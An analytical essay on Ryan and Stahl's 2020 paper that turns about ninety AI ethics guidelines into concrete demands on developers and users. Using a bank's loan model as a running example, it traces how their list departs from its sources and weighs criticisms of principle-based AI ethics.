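# Mark Ryan and Bernd Stahl on what AI ethics guidelines ask of developers and users

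## What did Ryan and Stahl set out to do, and how did they do it?

An AI ethics guideline is a document, usually without legal force, about how people ought to build or use artificial intelligence. Companies, governments, universities and campaign groups published dozens of them in the second half of the 2010s. In 2020 two academics, Mark Ryan and Bernd Carsten Stahl, published a paper, *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, that brings together the contents of about ninety of these documents for organisations that build or use AI systems. Ryan and Stahl arrange the material under eleven broad principles, such as transparency and privacy, and 61 narrower headings, which they call constituent ethical issues, such as explainability and redress. Under each heading, they briefly state what an organisation should do.

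In their review *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), three researchers at ETH Zurich, counted 84 AI ethics guidelines by April 2019, 88% of them dating from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18, and most of the others came from research institutions, intergovernmental bodies, charities and professional societies. Google and the German software firm SAP both published principles in 2018, and the G7 leaders issued a common vision for AI that June. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34 of the 84, while no African or South American country had one of its own in the collection. Jobin and colleagues attribute the surge to public fears about bias, lost jobs and misuse, and to the issuers' wish to shape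 AI ethics to suit their own priorities. They note that critics suspect companies of using such documents to avoid regulation.

Suppose a bank wants to use an AI system to decide on loans and needs to know what AI ethics guidelines require of it. Hardly any of the issuers wrote with the bank or its software supplier in mind. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues classified, three were specifically for developers or designers and five for the private sector. Another 27 were for several groups, 24 were for the issuer's own members or staff, and 13 named no audience. Ryan and Stahl found that the documents ran from one page to more than 266, and from "must do" rules to advice hedged with "if possible". Some required technical knowledge. Even after finding a principle such as fairness, the bank would not know from it which data to check or who should be able to appeal.

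Ryan and Stahl asked what practical guidance exists for people who develop or use AI. They assumed that the guidelines contained the answer, but that it was scattered across too many documents for anyone to find.

Both had worked on the ethics of computing for some time. Ryan, then in the philosophy department of KTH in Stockholm, had written case studies of AI in agriculture and in four European cities, and a paper on self-driving vehicles. Stahl was a professor of critical research in technology and directed the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility at De Montfort University in Leicester, according to his author profile at The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The profile also lists him as ethics director of the Human Brain Project, a large EU research programme, and coordinator of a project called SHERPA.

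SHERPA, an EU-funded project, paid for the paper. The project studied "smart information systems", its term for AI combined with the analysis of very large data sets. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, SHERPA had 11 partners from six European countries, including universities, companies, civil society groups, standards bodies, ethics committees and arts organisations. It planned case studies, a large online survey and draft terms of reference for a regulator. Ryan's staff page at Wageningen University & Research, Ryan's present employer, lists the project's budget as €3 million for 2018 to 2021.

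The *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society* received the manuscript on 11 December 2019 and accepted it on 13 May 2020, after two revisions. The University of Nottingham's repository record for Ryan and Stahl (2021) lists online publication on 9 June 2020 and publication in the journal's March 2021 issue. The paper's collection of guidelines stops in 2019.

### The review they built on

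Ryan and Stahl openly base most of their paper's structure on the work of Jobin and colleagues, who had asked whether the world was converging on a shared idea of ethical AI. The Zurich group searched four web pages that collect links to guidelines, ran six keyword searches on Google and read down to the 200th result, followed the references in the documents they found, and kept watching for new ones until 23 April 2019. One researcher then tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 tags, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted these 1,180 tags into thirteen categories, then merged those into eleven.

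The eleven principles are transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (not doing harm), responsibility, privacy, beneficence (doing good), freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity, and solidarity. None appears in all 84 documents. Transparency, the most common, appears in 73.

The issuers also agreed less on details than on the broad headings. Many wanted developers to disclose more, but they disagreed about whether that meant source code, the use of data, the limits of the system, the laws that apply or who is responsible. Some named developers as the responsible party, some designers, and some "institutions" or the industry as a whole. They also disagreed about whether an AI system could be accountable in the way a person is. Companies tended to speak of benefits to customers where others spoke of humanity, and one document extended the benefits to all sentient creatures.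 Most issuers who wrote about trust wanted more of it, but one warned against trusting AI too much. Jobin and colleagues concluded that the documents differ over what the principles mean, why they matter, whom and what they cover, and how to put them into effect.

For developers, then, the review by Jobin and colleagues was more a description of the disagreement than a set of instructions. Ryan and Stahl call it "merely descriptive" and say their own contribution is to present the normative content, meaning what the guidelines say people ought to do. This is a little unfair to Jobin and colleagues, who do report recommended measures for most of the principles. For justice they list five, including technical standards and testing, rights of appeal and a more diverse workforce. But they give each principle only a paragraph or two and present the measures as findings about a body of literature,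 which is too little guidance for running a project.

### Assembling the guidelines

Ryan and Stahl first searched three academic databases, Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, for terms including "AI ethics" and "AI guidelines". They compared the results with existing inventories, notably one kept by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, and a survey of European AI policy by the researcher Charlotte Stix. They collected whatever was publicly available and followed up references. Then they validated the set against Jobin's list.

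Ryan and Stahl probably found more of the guidelines through the lists than through the databases. Jobin and colleagues point out that such guidelines are grey literature, which academic databases do not index. The final collection is consistent with this, since it is Jobin's set plus nine documents. Ryan and Stahl do not report how many documents their own search found, or what rule they used to decide whether a document counted as a guideline.

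The nine additions are:

- a 2013 guideline on big data from an Australian marketing association
- the German Algo.Rules for the design of algorithmic systems
- the Barcelona Declaration
- data-protection guidelines from the Council of Europe
- big-data guidelines from Ontario's privacy commissioner
- the OECD's recommendation on AI
- a model governance framework from Singapore
- the British government's Data Ethics Framework
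- a United Nations note on big data and development

More than half of the nine additions are about data first and AI second, which shifts the collection somewhat towards SHERPA's own subject. Eight of the nine are also among the 25 guidelines that the project had already analysed in detail in *Guidelines for the development and use of SIS* (Brey, Lundgren and colleagues, 2019). Ryan was one of that report's main authors, and it is dated less than two weeks before the journal received his and Stahl's manuscript.

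In their method section, Ryan and Stahl write that they analysed 91 sets of guidelines, 82 from Jobin and colleagues and nine more. But Jobin and colleagues report 84, and Ryan and Stahl's appendix lists all 84 plus the nine additions, for a total of 93. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

Ryan and Stahl use at least one more source that the appendix doesn't list. They attribute demands six times to a 2018 report on research ethics in machine learning by the French committee CERNA, but the appendix lists only CERNA's earlier report on robotics.

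The exact number of guidelines matters little here, because Ryan and Stahl list the demands the guidelines contain and do not calculate what share of guidelines contains each one. "About ninety" is a safe figure, but it does not mean ninety independent opinions. The collection includes three yearly reports from the AI Now Institute, an American research centre, two versions of one document from the engineers' association IEEE, and two documents each from IBM, Intel and Microsoft.

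### From headings to demands

After assembling the documents, Ryan and Stahl did a thematic analysis, reading the texts closely and sorting passages under recurring themes. Their account of where the themes came from is puzzling. They write that they started with the principles of the European Commission's expert group, used these as "high-level coding points", and then identified what fell under each. A paragraph later they write that they followed Jobin's sub-categories. The paper's eleven headings are Jobin's. For instance, the expert group's requirement of technical robustness and safety is not one of the headings, and security and safety are under non-maleficence instead. Ryan and Stahl do not explain how they got from one scheme to the other.

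Ryan and Stahl took much more from Jobin and colleagues than the eleven principles. Their table of constituent issues is nearly identical to Jobin and colleagues' table of codes, with the principles in the same order and 61 entries that correspond one to one. They changed "trust" to "trustworthiness" and dropped a few brackets and a qualifier. They kept even near-synonyms apart, so explainability, explicability, understandability and interpretability each have a heading. They say they did this because different documents discuss the terms separately and they preferred to err on the side of inclusion. As a result, 61 is closer to a count of the terms in use than to a count of distinct duties.

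A couple of the labels inherited from Jobin and colleagues also seem to have changed meaning. Jobin and colleagues mention "challenge" when discussing people's chance to contest decisions about them. Ryan and Stahl use the heading for protecting whistleblowers and employees who object on grounds of conscience, and they discuss contesting decisions under redress and empowerment. More strangely, they use "social security" for demands about elections and accurate political information, whereas Jobin and colleagues report calls for a strong social safety net under solidarity.

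The text under the headings is new. Ryan and Stahl took guidance from the documents and rewrote it as instructions, typically in the form "AI organisations should...", where "AI organisations" means both developers and organisational users. They are reporting the guidelines' advice, not endorsing it. Auditing shows how their paper differs from the earlier review by Jobin and colleagues, which records that data protection offices and non-profit organisations are the main proponents of audits, while technical solutions are proposed mostly by the private sector. Ryan and Stahl write that AI organisations should document how their systems make certain decisions and be able to reproduce those decisions for audits, and they credit this to a software industry association. The bank can act on that instruction, but can't tell from it which groups favour audits and which prefer other measures.

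Ryan and Stahl acknowledge that they give only minimal references for each heading, because Jobin and colleagues had already matched guidelines to issues. They do not report how many people sorted the passages under these headings, or whether two people working separately would have put the same passage in the same place. Readers can still trace most individual demands to a named document and check them there, but they cannot tell from the paper what Ryan and Stahl read and left out.

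Ryan and Stahl set out to keep only the advice in the guidelines that concerns people who build AI or deploy it in their work, and to leave out advice for policymakers, educators, civil society groups and professional bodies. End users, the individuals who deal with a system, appear in the list as people to inform and protect.

This selection was difficult because many of the documents were written for readers other than AI developers and users. One demand is that AI organisations find solutions to some of the world's greatest problems, such as curing diseases. Ryan and Stahl credit it to a 2017 paper by the chip maker Intel, *Artificial Intelligence: The Public Policy Opportunity*, which Jobin and colleagues class as written for policymakers. Another demand, that organisations monitor their data and algorithms, comes from a European Parliament report for lawmakers. Addressing the second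 demand to companies may do no harm, since they would have to follow any such rule that lawmakers adopted for them. But addressing the first to companies turns advice meant for governments into a duty for every firm that uses AI, including the bank with its loan system. Ryan and Stahl do not indicate which demands they redirected in this way.

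## What do the guidelines ask of those who build and use AI?

Ryan and Stahl list a handful of demands under most of their 61 constituent issues. The demands all come from guidelines published by 2019. The table shows how many of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed mention each of the eleven principles. It also gives each principle's number of constituent issues and one typical demand, with the body that Ryan and Stahl credit for it.

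| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Constituent issues | A typical demand | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 8 | Be open about why the organisation uses AI and what benefits and harms may follow | IBM |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 16 | Invest in ways to find and reduce unfair bias | International conference of data protection commissioners |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 9 | Test algorithms regularly to check that they do no harm | Association for Computing Machinery |
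| Responsibility | 60 | 4 | Keep records that make it possible to establish liability | IEEE |
| Privacy | 47 | 2 | Collect personal data only where necessary and relevant | Norwegian Data Protection Authority |
| Beneficence | 41 | 6 | Make sure that a system's benefits to people exceed its costs | Australian government |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 7 | Leave users in control of their decisions | Council of Europe |
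| Trust | 28 | 1 | Prove that the organisation is trustworthy and its technology reliable | Center for Democracy and Technology |
| Sustainability | 14 | 4 | Keep the ecological footprint of AI to a minimum | Green Digital Working Group |
| Dignity | 13 | 1 | Make it clear to users that they are dealing with AI and not a person | European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies |
| Solidarity | 6 | 3 | Share the benefits of AI fairly | Finnish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment |

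The document counts measure how often issuers raise a theme, not how many of them make the demand in the same row, and they leave out the nine guidelines that Ryan and Stahl added. A theme's number of constituent issues is no better a measure of its importance. Privacy has two and appears in 47 documents, while freedom and autonomy has seven and appears in 34.

A later, larger review, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), sorted 200 guidelines under 17 principles and found much the same themes at the top. It also ranked highly a combined category of reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, which appears in 78% of the documents. But 129 of the 200 guidelines date from 2017 to 2019, so the similarity mostly confirms what issuers were writing in those years.

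### Transparency

The demands for transparency cover both the organisation and the AI system. The University of Montreal wants developers to show their codes of ethics to public authorities, to the organisations that use their systems and, where possible, to the public. The German Algo.Rules require companies to explain the possible flaws and harms of their AI without jargon.

The French data protection authority wants an organisation to be able to explain what data goes into its system, what comes out, what the algorithm does and what it is for. CERNA, the French research ethics committee, asks for data that can be traced back to where, how and when it was captured, cleaned and analysed. The American Medical Association wants external auditors to be able to reproduce a system's decisions. To meet that last demand, the bank would have to keep each loan applicant's data and the exact version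 of the model that scored it, so that an auditor could rerun the case and get the same answer. These demands are among the most usable in the list because an outsider can check whether the bank has met them.

Some systems are "black boxes", meaning people cannot follow how they reach a decision. Citing the AI Now Institute's 2017 report, Ryan and Stahl write that organisations in high-stakes fields, such as welfare, medicine and the courts, should "reconsider" whether to use them. AI Now Institute (2017) took a stronger position when it announced the report, calling for an end to black-box predictive systems in core public institutions. The recommendations, reprinted in *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies*, state that such agencies "should no longer use" these systems, including ones they license from outside vendors, and that the public should at a minimum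 be able to audit, test and review them. One of the institute's examples is a group of Texas teachers who successfully sued their school district for evaluating them with a black-box algorithm.

So Ryan and Stahl changed a recommendation to stop into one to reconsider. They also dropped the restriction to public agencies, which matters to the bank. Lending may well count as high-stakes, but the institute addressed this recommendation to core public agencies, and a bank is not one.

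### Justice and fairness

The demands under this principle cover most of a system's life, beginning with its data. The European Commission's expert group wants data to represent the population on which the system will be used. If the bank has rarely lent to young people, its records contain little evidence of how they repay, and a model trained on those records may misjudge them. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, wants organisations to keep out errors that would corrupt decisions.

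Ryan and Stahl take the broadest demand about bias from The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, under which developers should look for unfair bias at every stage of development and eliminate what they find. CERNA is more specific about where to look, naming the training data, human prejudice and the results. The Council of Europe wants an organisation that shows any sign of unfair bias to demonstrate to a competent authority that it has removed the bias. None of these demands specifies how large a gap in approval rates between two groups counts as unfair, so the bank would have to decide that itself.

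Ryan and Stahl also credit a French strategy paper with the idea of "discrimination impact assessments", which organisations would carry out before using a system. The same sentence refers to the Equality Act 2010, which is a British law, so they may have mistakenly combined two sources.

Other demands concern how people can question or challenge a decision after it is made. Singapore's data protection commission gives an example much like the bank's, in which an algorithm leads to the refusal of a loan. It wants organisations to be clear about whether the customer can have the decision reversed by proving that they are creditworthy. FATML, a group of researchers on fairness in machine learning, asks for visible and timely redress for people whom a system has harmed. Algo.Rules includes a right to complain and to request a justification, and Smart Dubai, a government body, wants explanations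 to be free and easy to use.

Ryan and Stahl's demand for reversible outcomes is less faithful to the source they cite, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018). They describe a duty to restrict the autonomy of AI and to make outcomes reversible when there is harm. But *AI4People* is about making a machine's autonomy reversible, so that people can take back control, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. The bank could meet that demand by letting its staff take over from the system and still have no way to reopen a refused loan.

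### Non-maleficence

According to Jobin and colleagues, harm in the guidelines mostly means discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. Ryan and Stahl list discrimination and privacy under other principles, and most of the demands here are about testing, security and control.

Under Algo.Rules, developers must assess and document a system's objectives and expected impact during development, test its security before it goes into use, and keep reviewing its effects. SAP wants real-world tests before, during and after deployment. The non-profit Internet Society wants people to be able to interrupt or shut down a system when it might do harm. IEEE wants AI to "fail gracefully", for instance by shutting down safely or switching to a safe mode. In the bank's case, a safe mode could mean that staff take over all applications until the fault is fixed.

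Ryan and Stahl state some demands more broadly than the original guidelines do. They write that organisations must assess the public safety risks of their AI, and cite The Public Voice. The Public Voice's guideline applies this duty only to AI systems that "direct or control physical devices". A loan model controls no device, so the bank has this duty only under Ryan and Stahl's version. They also write that AI that replaces human activity should at least reduce harm before it goes on the market. Their source is a German government ethics commission on automated driving. Regulators can compare accident rates for cars, but it is much less clear what they would compare for a loan officer.

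### Responsibility

The distinction between developers and organisational users matters most for responsibility. Developers are primarily responsible for how a system is designed and functions, so the burden "often" falls on them when it makes an error or does harm. Organisational users are responsible when the problem comes from how they deploy or use the system. The supplier would be responsible if its software miscalculated applicants' incomes, while the bank would be responsible if it used a model built for car loans to assess mortgages.

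This division is probably the most useful thing in the paper for someone drafting a contract, but its source is unclear. Ryan and Stahl cite the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and FATML only after the next demand, that an organisation using AI should allocate responsibilities clearly and plan for possible harms. They also cite CERNA for the need to distinguish designers from organisational users for legal reasons, but that demand does not specify who should be responsible for what.

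Some faults involve both the supplier and the bank. Suppose the supplier trains the model on the bank's own lending records, which reflect decades of prejudice. The fault is in the model's design, but it came from the bank's data. In Ryan and Stahl's account, the guidelines contain no rule for this beyond a general demand that AI organisations answer for the consequences of poor data. They do include measures for finding out afterwards what happened. IEEE recommends record-keeping, registration and documentation, and the data protection commissioners recommend audits, monitoring and impact assessments. The University of Montreal wants people who discover errors, security breaches or data leaks to report them to the authorities and others concerned, and if necessary to the public.

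Algo.Rules requires that in all such cases a legal person, meaning a person or organisation that the law can hold liable, be accountable for harm caused by AI, and that nobody shift the blame to the tool. But Corrêa and colleagues found that while most documents make developers responsible for their projects, some extend responsibility to users and even to algorithms. Their example is *The Ethics of Code*, by the British software company Sage. Ryan and Stahl's collection includes that document too, and they cite it on diversity and accessibility, but they do not mention its position on accountability, so their list makes the question look more settled than it was.

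### Privacy

Ryan and Stahl note that privacy had become a prominent concern since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) came into force in 2018. Many of the demands under the privacy principle, such as the Norwegian authority's demand to collect as little personal data as possible, restate or refer to data protection law. The Ontario privacy commissioner recommends removing identifying details from data, watching for anomalies and maintaining good cybersecurity.

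Several issuers also call for privacy by design, which means building protection into a system from the start. The Norwegian authority advises organisations that buy ready-made AI that they can demand privacy by design from the seller. This is one of the few demands that fit the bank's position exactly, since the bank can make it a condition of the purchase.

Consent is discussed under privacy, but most of the detail is under freedom and autonomy. A United Nations guidance note requires organisations to explain how they will use personal data and get agreement before they use it. The ICO adds that, where consent is the legal basis, any new use of the data must be compatible with the original terms. The Council of Europe is stricter and rules out processing that the person concerned considers inappropriate or objectionable. Taken literally, this would let any loan applicant stop the bank from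 scoring them.

The Public Voice's guidelines prohibit any institution from establishing or maintaining a secret profiling system, which would matter to a lender. Ryan and Stahl cite these guidelines five times, on bias, security and safety, but do not list this ban.

### The six less common principles

Beneficence, or doing good, appears in 41 of the 84 documents, against 60 for non-maleficence. Ryan and Stahl remark that the AI ethics literature often overlooks beneficence because people assume AI will bring benefits. The Information Accountability Foundation, a research organisation, makes one of the more concrete demands, which is to map out a system's benefits and who receives them. The bank might find that its loan model saves it money but does little for applicants. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, wants AI organisations to avoid an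 arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, but this gives a bank no guidance.

Many of the other demands under beneficence are very broad. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, cite several of Ryan and Stahl's headings, including "common good", "well-being" and "peace", as too general to guide work in a particular profession, such as medicine, where doctors have duties of confidentiality, or law, where lawyers have to take a client's side. The criticism seems right for beneficence, but it is less fair to "non-bias", another of their examples, because Ryan and Stahl list fairly specific steps under that heading.

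On freedom and autonomy, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies warns against "illegitimately and surreptitiously reducing options for and knowledge of citizens". The ICO wants people to have the right to challenge decisions that may harm their liberties. *AI4People* gives a fuller account, in which people may hand decisions to a machine for good reasons, such as efficiency, but should keep the power to choose which decisions to hand over and to take them back.

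The principle of trust has only one constituent issue. Ryan and Stahl observe that most of the guidelines that mention trust date from after 2017. The Royal Society recommends building it through accountability, transparency and safety, while Intel recommends demonstrating that a system is secure. Most of these measures already fall under other principles on the list.

According to Ryan and Stahl, sustainability was not "an overly pressing concern" in most of the guidelines. The European Parliament calls for efficient use of energy and resources, renewable materials and minimal waste. COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, wants assessments of a system to cover its resource use and environmental impact over its whole life. Jobin and colleagues considered the neglect of sustainability a problem because AI needs a lot of computing power and therefore energy.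 Sustainability was still among the least mentioned principles in Corrêa and colleagues' larger collection.

On dignity, the Commission's expert group asks that AI respect people's physical and mental integrity and their sense of identity. On solidarity, the University of Montreal asks that AI support the bonds between people and between generations, or at least not damage them. The expert group adds that nobody should use AI to undermine elections.

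Later researchers can easily leave out sustainability, dignity and solidarity when they summarise the field. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) compares earlier reviews of AI principles and adds these three for completeness, on the grounds that none of the reviews mentioned them. But one of those reviews, by Jobin and colleagues, counts all three. The comparison appears to have used only the five principles on which Jobin and colleagues found the most agreement.

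### Demands that fall under several principles

Some demands appear under more than one of the eleven principles. Ryan and Stahl list the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine under transparency, citing a British research funding council, and under dignity, citing the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. They list protection for whistleblowers under justice, citing the AI Now Institute, and under non-maleficence, citing the Commission's expert group.

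This is partly because issuers want the same thing for different reasons. Jobin and colleagues had also found contact between people and AI under both transparency and dignity. The reasons can matter in practice. A clear notice on the bank's chat page should be enough if the aim is to inform customers, but if the aim is to respect their dignity, some might still object to having a machine handle their case.

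Other placements are harder to explain. Ryan and Stahl use "disclosure", a heading within transparency, for the demand that AI should collect little or no personal data and that organisations should anonymise and encrypt any they collect. This is a privacy demand, except for the part that concerns disclosure, which is that organisations should be able to show an outside auditor that they comply. Explicability is another example. In *AI4People* it covers both how a system works and who is responsible for how it works, but Ryan and Stahl use the heading mainly for explanation and tracing, and put accountability under responsibility.

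The bank therefore could not safely give each principle to a different department. Demands for accurate data appear under transparency, justice, responsibility and privacy, and demands for outside audits appear under transparency, justice and non-maleficence. An employee who wanted to know when to switch the loan system off would find human interruption and safe failure under non-maleficence, but would have to look under justice for the "termination obligation". This rule requires an organisation to shut down a system that is no longer under human control. Ryan and Stahl credit it to the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. It also appears under the same name in The Public Voice's guidelines, so the employee should check those first.

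## What moral force do the demands have, and do they fit together?

Ryan and Stahl are "mapping" the guidelines' recommendations, and they say they don't endorse all of them or suggest that people always have to follow them. When they write that AI organisations should look for unfair bias, for example, "should" means only that some document in their collection suggests that doing so is morally appropriate. They leave aside whether the demands are justified or consistent with one another.

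This use of "should" is ordinary. A London lawyer can tell a client what French law requires without approving of it, and will soon stop adding "according to French law" to every sentence.

But elsewhere Ryan and Stahl promise more, writing that the paper specifies "what users and developers should do to carry out their moral responsibilities". This fits with mapping if they mean the responsibilities that guideline issuers ascribe to developers and users. If they mean the responsibilities these groups really have, they need the justification they chose to leave out. So the paper is consistent only on the first reading. On that reading it is also a work of description, like the review by Jobin and colleagues that Ryan and Stahl call "merely descriptive", though what their own paper describes is more useful to a developer.

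Ryan and Stahl also do not always keep to mapping what the guidelines say. Under "liberty" they cite no AI guideline, only the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under "freedom" they write, without a source, that developers should make sure AI does not harm people through tracking, censorship or surveillance. These demands are reasonable, but a reader cannot tell whether they come from an issuer of guidelines or from Ryan and Stahl.

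### What agreement among issuers can show

Even if all of the roughly ninety guidelines contained the same demand, their issuers could all be wrong. Agreement is better evidence when people reach it separately, and some of these issuers did not. Mittelstadt (2019) reports in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that *AI4People* found AI principles converging on the four classic principles of medical ethics (autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice), and that the OECD and the European Commission's expert group then endorsed this finding. All three documents are in the collection, but they are hardly independent evidence for those principles.

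The agreement is also less firm than it looks, because issuers can mean different things by the same principle. In *From What to How*, a review of tools for AI ethics, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) call it "fragile". They still value it as a common framework, because without one people would find it harder to design AI together.

Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle does not extend to the specific rules people derive from it. Everyone at the bank may agree that lending should be fair. One manager concludes that different groups should have equal approval rates, and another that applicants with the same income and debts should get the same answer. Their agreement on fairness doesn't favor either rule, so each manager has to argue for the rule itself.

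Agreement among guidelines can show where rules are likely to come from. Héder (2020), in *A criticism of AI ethics guidelines*, looked closely at seven influential guidelines and noted that the EU expert group's were meant to feed into legislation and IEEE's into a series of technical standards. A bank that saw the same demand in several of these documents in 2020 had a good practical reason to prepare for it. It also had some moral reason to take the demand seriously, since a company that rejects what so many others ask for should at least be able to explain why.

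### How demands changed on their way into the list

Ryan and Stahl use "should" for most demands, "must" for some and "may" for a few, but they do not explain whether these verbs follow the issuers' own, which varied just as much. They also give very different issuers the same standing. The expert group behind the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments on it in an open consultation. Ryan and Stahl credit one demand to this group and, a few lines away, credit a company's blog, the Unity Blog, with the demand that AI teams not knowingly undermine democratic government. That demand may well be right, but its issuer's authority gives it little support.

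Most demands have a single citation, and because the references are deliberately minimal, readers cannot tell from the bank whether such a demand appears in one guideline or thirty.

Some demands also differ in content or strength from their sources. Under "precaution", Ryan and Stahl write that AI organisations may take advice from lawyers, ethicists and policy analysts, and that if no consensus is possible, development "should not proceed in that form". They cite page 20 of the expert group's guidelines, but there the expert group is discussing what to do when its own requirements conflict. It wants organisations to identify the interests and values at stake, acknowledge the trade-off and assess the risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights. If they find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the development, deployment and use of the system should not go ahead in that form.

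These conditions are different. Suppose the bank asks three advisers about its loan model. Under Ryan and Stahl's version, one adviser's objection could block a harmless system, and the bank could go ahead with a harmful one if all three agreed. Under the expert group's version, the trade-off itself has to be acceptable, however many advisers agree. Ryan and Stahl also mention only development, while the expert group's version covers deployment and use, which are the bank's part of the work.

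Ryan and Stahl strengthened a demand about personal data. They attribute to the expert group the demand that AI collect "little to no personal data" and that any data it does require be protected. The closest passage in the guidelines is a question for organisations to ask themselves, which is whether they considered ways to develop the system with little or no use of potentially sensitive or personal data. The bank could truthfully answer that it had considered this and found that it needed the data. Ryan and Stahl turned a prompt to think about alternatives into a presumption against collecting the data. In contrast, they softened the AI Now Institute's recommendation on black-box systems.

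In another case, under "autonomy", Ryan and Stahl quote the expert group's general statement that user autonomy "must be central to the system's functionality" but leave out the more specific sentence that follows. There the expert group explains that the key to this is people's right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The omitted sentence is much more useful to a bank that uses software to refuse loans.

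Many demands in the list also have AI as their grammatical subject, such as the demand that AI should not discriminate. Héder notes that it is often hard to tell whether issuers mean such a norm for the developer or the machine, especially when the norm is about avoiding bias. A loan model cannot have a moral duty, so somebody has to make sure it doesn't discriminate. In their sentence, Ryan and Stahl do not specify whether the supplier, the bank or both must do this.

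### Can more detail answer the critics of principles?

Mittelstadt argues against relying on principles by comparing AI with medicine, where principles have worked fairly well. Doctors share the aim of improving their patients' health and have a fiduciary duty to put patients' interests first. The supplier of the bank's loan model has no such duty to loan applicants, and its managers answer to shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association adopted its first code in 1847 and has revised it since, and the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' experiments on humans. AI developers come from many disciplines with different norms, and may never see how their decisions affect people.

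The other two differences concern how principles are put into practice. Doctors usually follow hospital policies and precedents that already reflect principles such as beneficence, rather than reasoning directly from the principles, and ethics committees deal with the hard cases. AI development has no comparably proven methods, and researchers have mostly tried out the existing ones in universities. Finally, a negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional body can usually keep working because the job requires no licence.

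Ryan and Stahl respond to one part of this argument, the charge that principles create an appearance of moral consensus and hide the difficult questions in the details. They hope their work "goes some way" towards answering that charge, since it supplies the details. Mittelstadt thanks Stahl for comments on the paper that makes the argument, so Stahl knew of it early.

Detail does help with the lack of established norms and of methods for applying principles. A developer can do more with an instruction to check the training data for human prejudice than with an instruction to be fair. Detail can also reveal disagreements. In their entry on consent, Ryan and Stahl include both the British regulator's fairly permissive rule on new uses of data and the Council of Europe's much stricter one, but leave readers to notice the difference. If each step from a principle to a specific rule needs its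 own justification, as Mittelstadt argues, a longer list of rules needs more justification.

No list of demands can remedy the lack of a shared aim or the lack of sanctions. However precise the demands are, they do not make the supplier put applicants before shareholders. Mittelstadt's proposals include licences for developers of high-risk systems and binding ways to hold organisations to account.

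Mittelstadt thinks principles are insufficient. Munn (2022) goes further in *The uselessness of AI ethics* and calls them meaningless, isolated and toothless. Munn argues that they are meaningless because companies can define words such as "sustainability" to suit themselves, and even the oil and gas industry promotes AI as sustainable. They are isolated because technology companies and computing degrees pay little attention to ethics, and toothless because there is no penalty for ignoring them. Munn also considers them a "dangerous distraction" that takes money and people away from better work, such as tackling wider injustice or improving accuracy and auditing.

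Some of Munn's criticisms are less convincing against detailed guidelines than against vague statements of principle. Auditing and accurate data, which Munn offers as alternatives, are among the most frequent demands in Ryan and Stahl's list. A guideline can also deal with a disputed word by requiring the organisation to choose a definition, publish it and show that its system satisfies it. Customers could then object to the definition. The lack of penalties is a reason to add enforcement, which lawmakers or standards bodies could do while keeping the guidelines' content. But Munn has a point about who chooses the definitions, because a bank that may choose its own measure of fairness can choose one that its model already passes.

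### A conflict within the list

Suppose the bank buys a credit-scoring model that approves 60% of applicants in one ethnic group and 45% in another. The bank can discover this only if it knows applicants' ethnicity. It may have no record of that, and would then have to ask them or infer it from something like their names and postcodes. According to Ryan and Stahl, IBM wants both developers and organisational users to analyse their systems for unfair bias. The bank therefore has a reason to obtain data on ethnicity, even though the demand to collect little or no personal data counts against doing so.

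Inferring the groups as a compromise makes the test less accurate. If the groups are equal in size and the bank guesses right for four in five members of each, with errors unrelated to who gets a loan, the people it assigns to the first group have an approval rate of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%. The rate for those it assigns to the second is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%. The bank measures a gap of 9 percentage points when the true gap is 15. It has also created new personal data, some of it wrong, about people who never supplied it.

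The Norwegian data protection authority's demand is less strict, since it allows an organisation to collect data that is necessary and relevant. The bank could argue that it needs data on group membership to test for bias, and could keep this data away from the staff who decide on loans. This seems the most sensible solution, but the bank has then already decided that finding bias is important enough to justify collecting sensitive data, and it can't get that judgement from the list.

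Even with perfect data, the bank would not know whether the gap was unfair. If 60 of every 100 applicants in the first group would repay a loan, and 45 of every 100 in the second, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would produce the bank's figures. Equalising the rates at 60% would then mean lending to 15 people in every 100 in the second group who would not repay, and equalising them at 45% would mean refusing 15 good borrowers in every 100 in the first. But if 60 of every 100 applicants in both groups would repay, the same figures mean that the model turns away at least 15 good borrowers in every 100 in the second group. To tell these situations apart, the bank needs repayment records by group, which means collecting more personal data, and it has no such records for the people it refused.

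Ryan and Stahl do not rank the principles in a way that would settle these conflicts. The closest their list comes is the German commission on automated driving's demand to give priority to protecting human life, which does not help with loans. CERNA wants organisations to identify any tension between performance and explainability but, in Ryan and Stahl's account, does not tell them how to resolve it. Ryan and Stahl name privacy and transparency as a typical conflict, remark that many others are easy to imagine, and conclude that practical guidelines still need mechanisms for finding and dealing with such conflicts.

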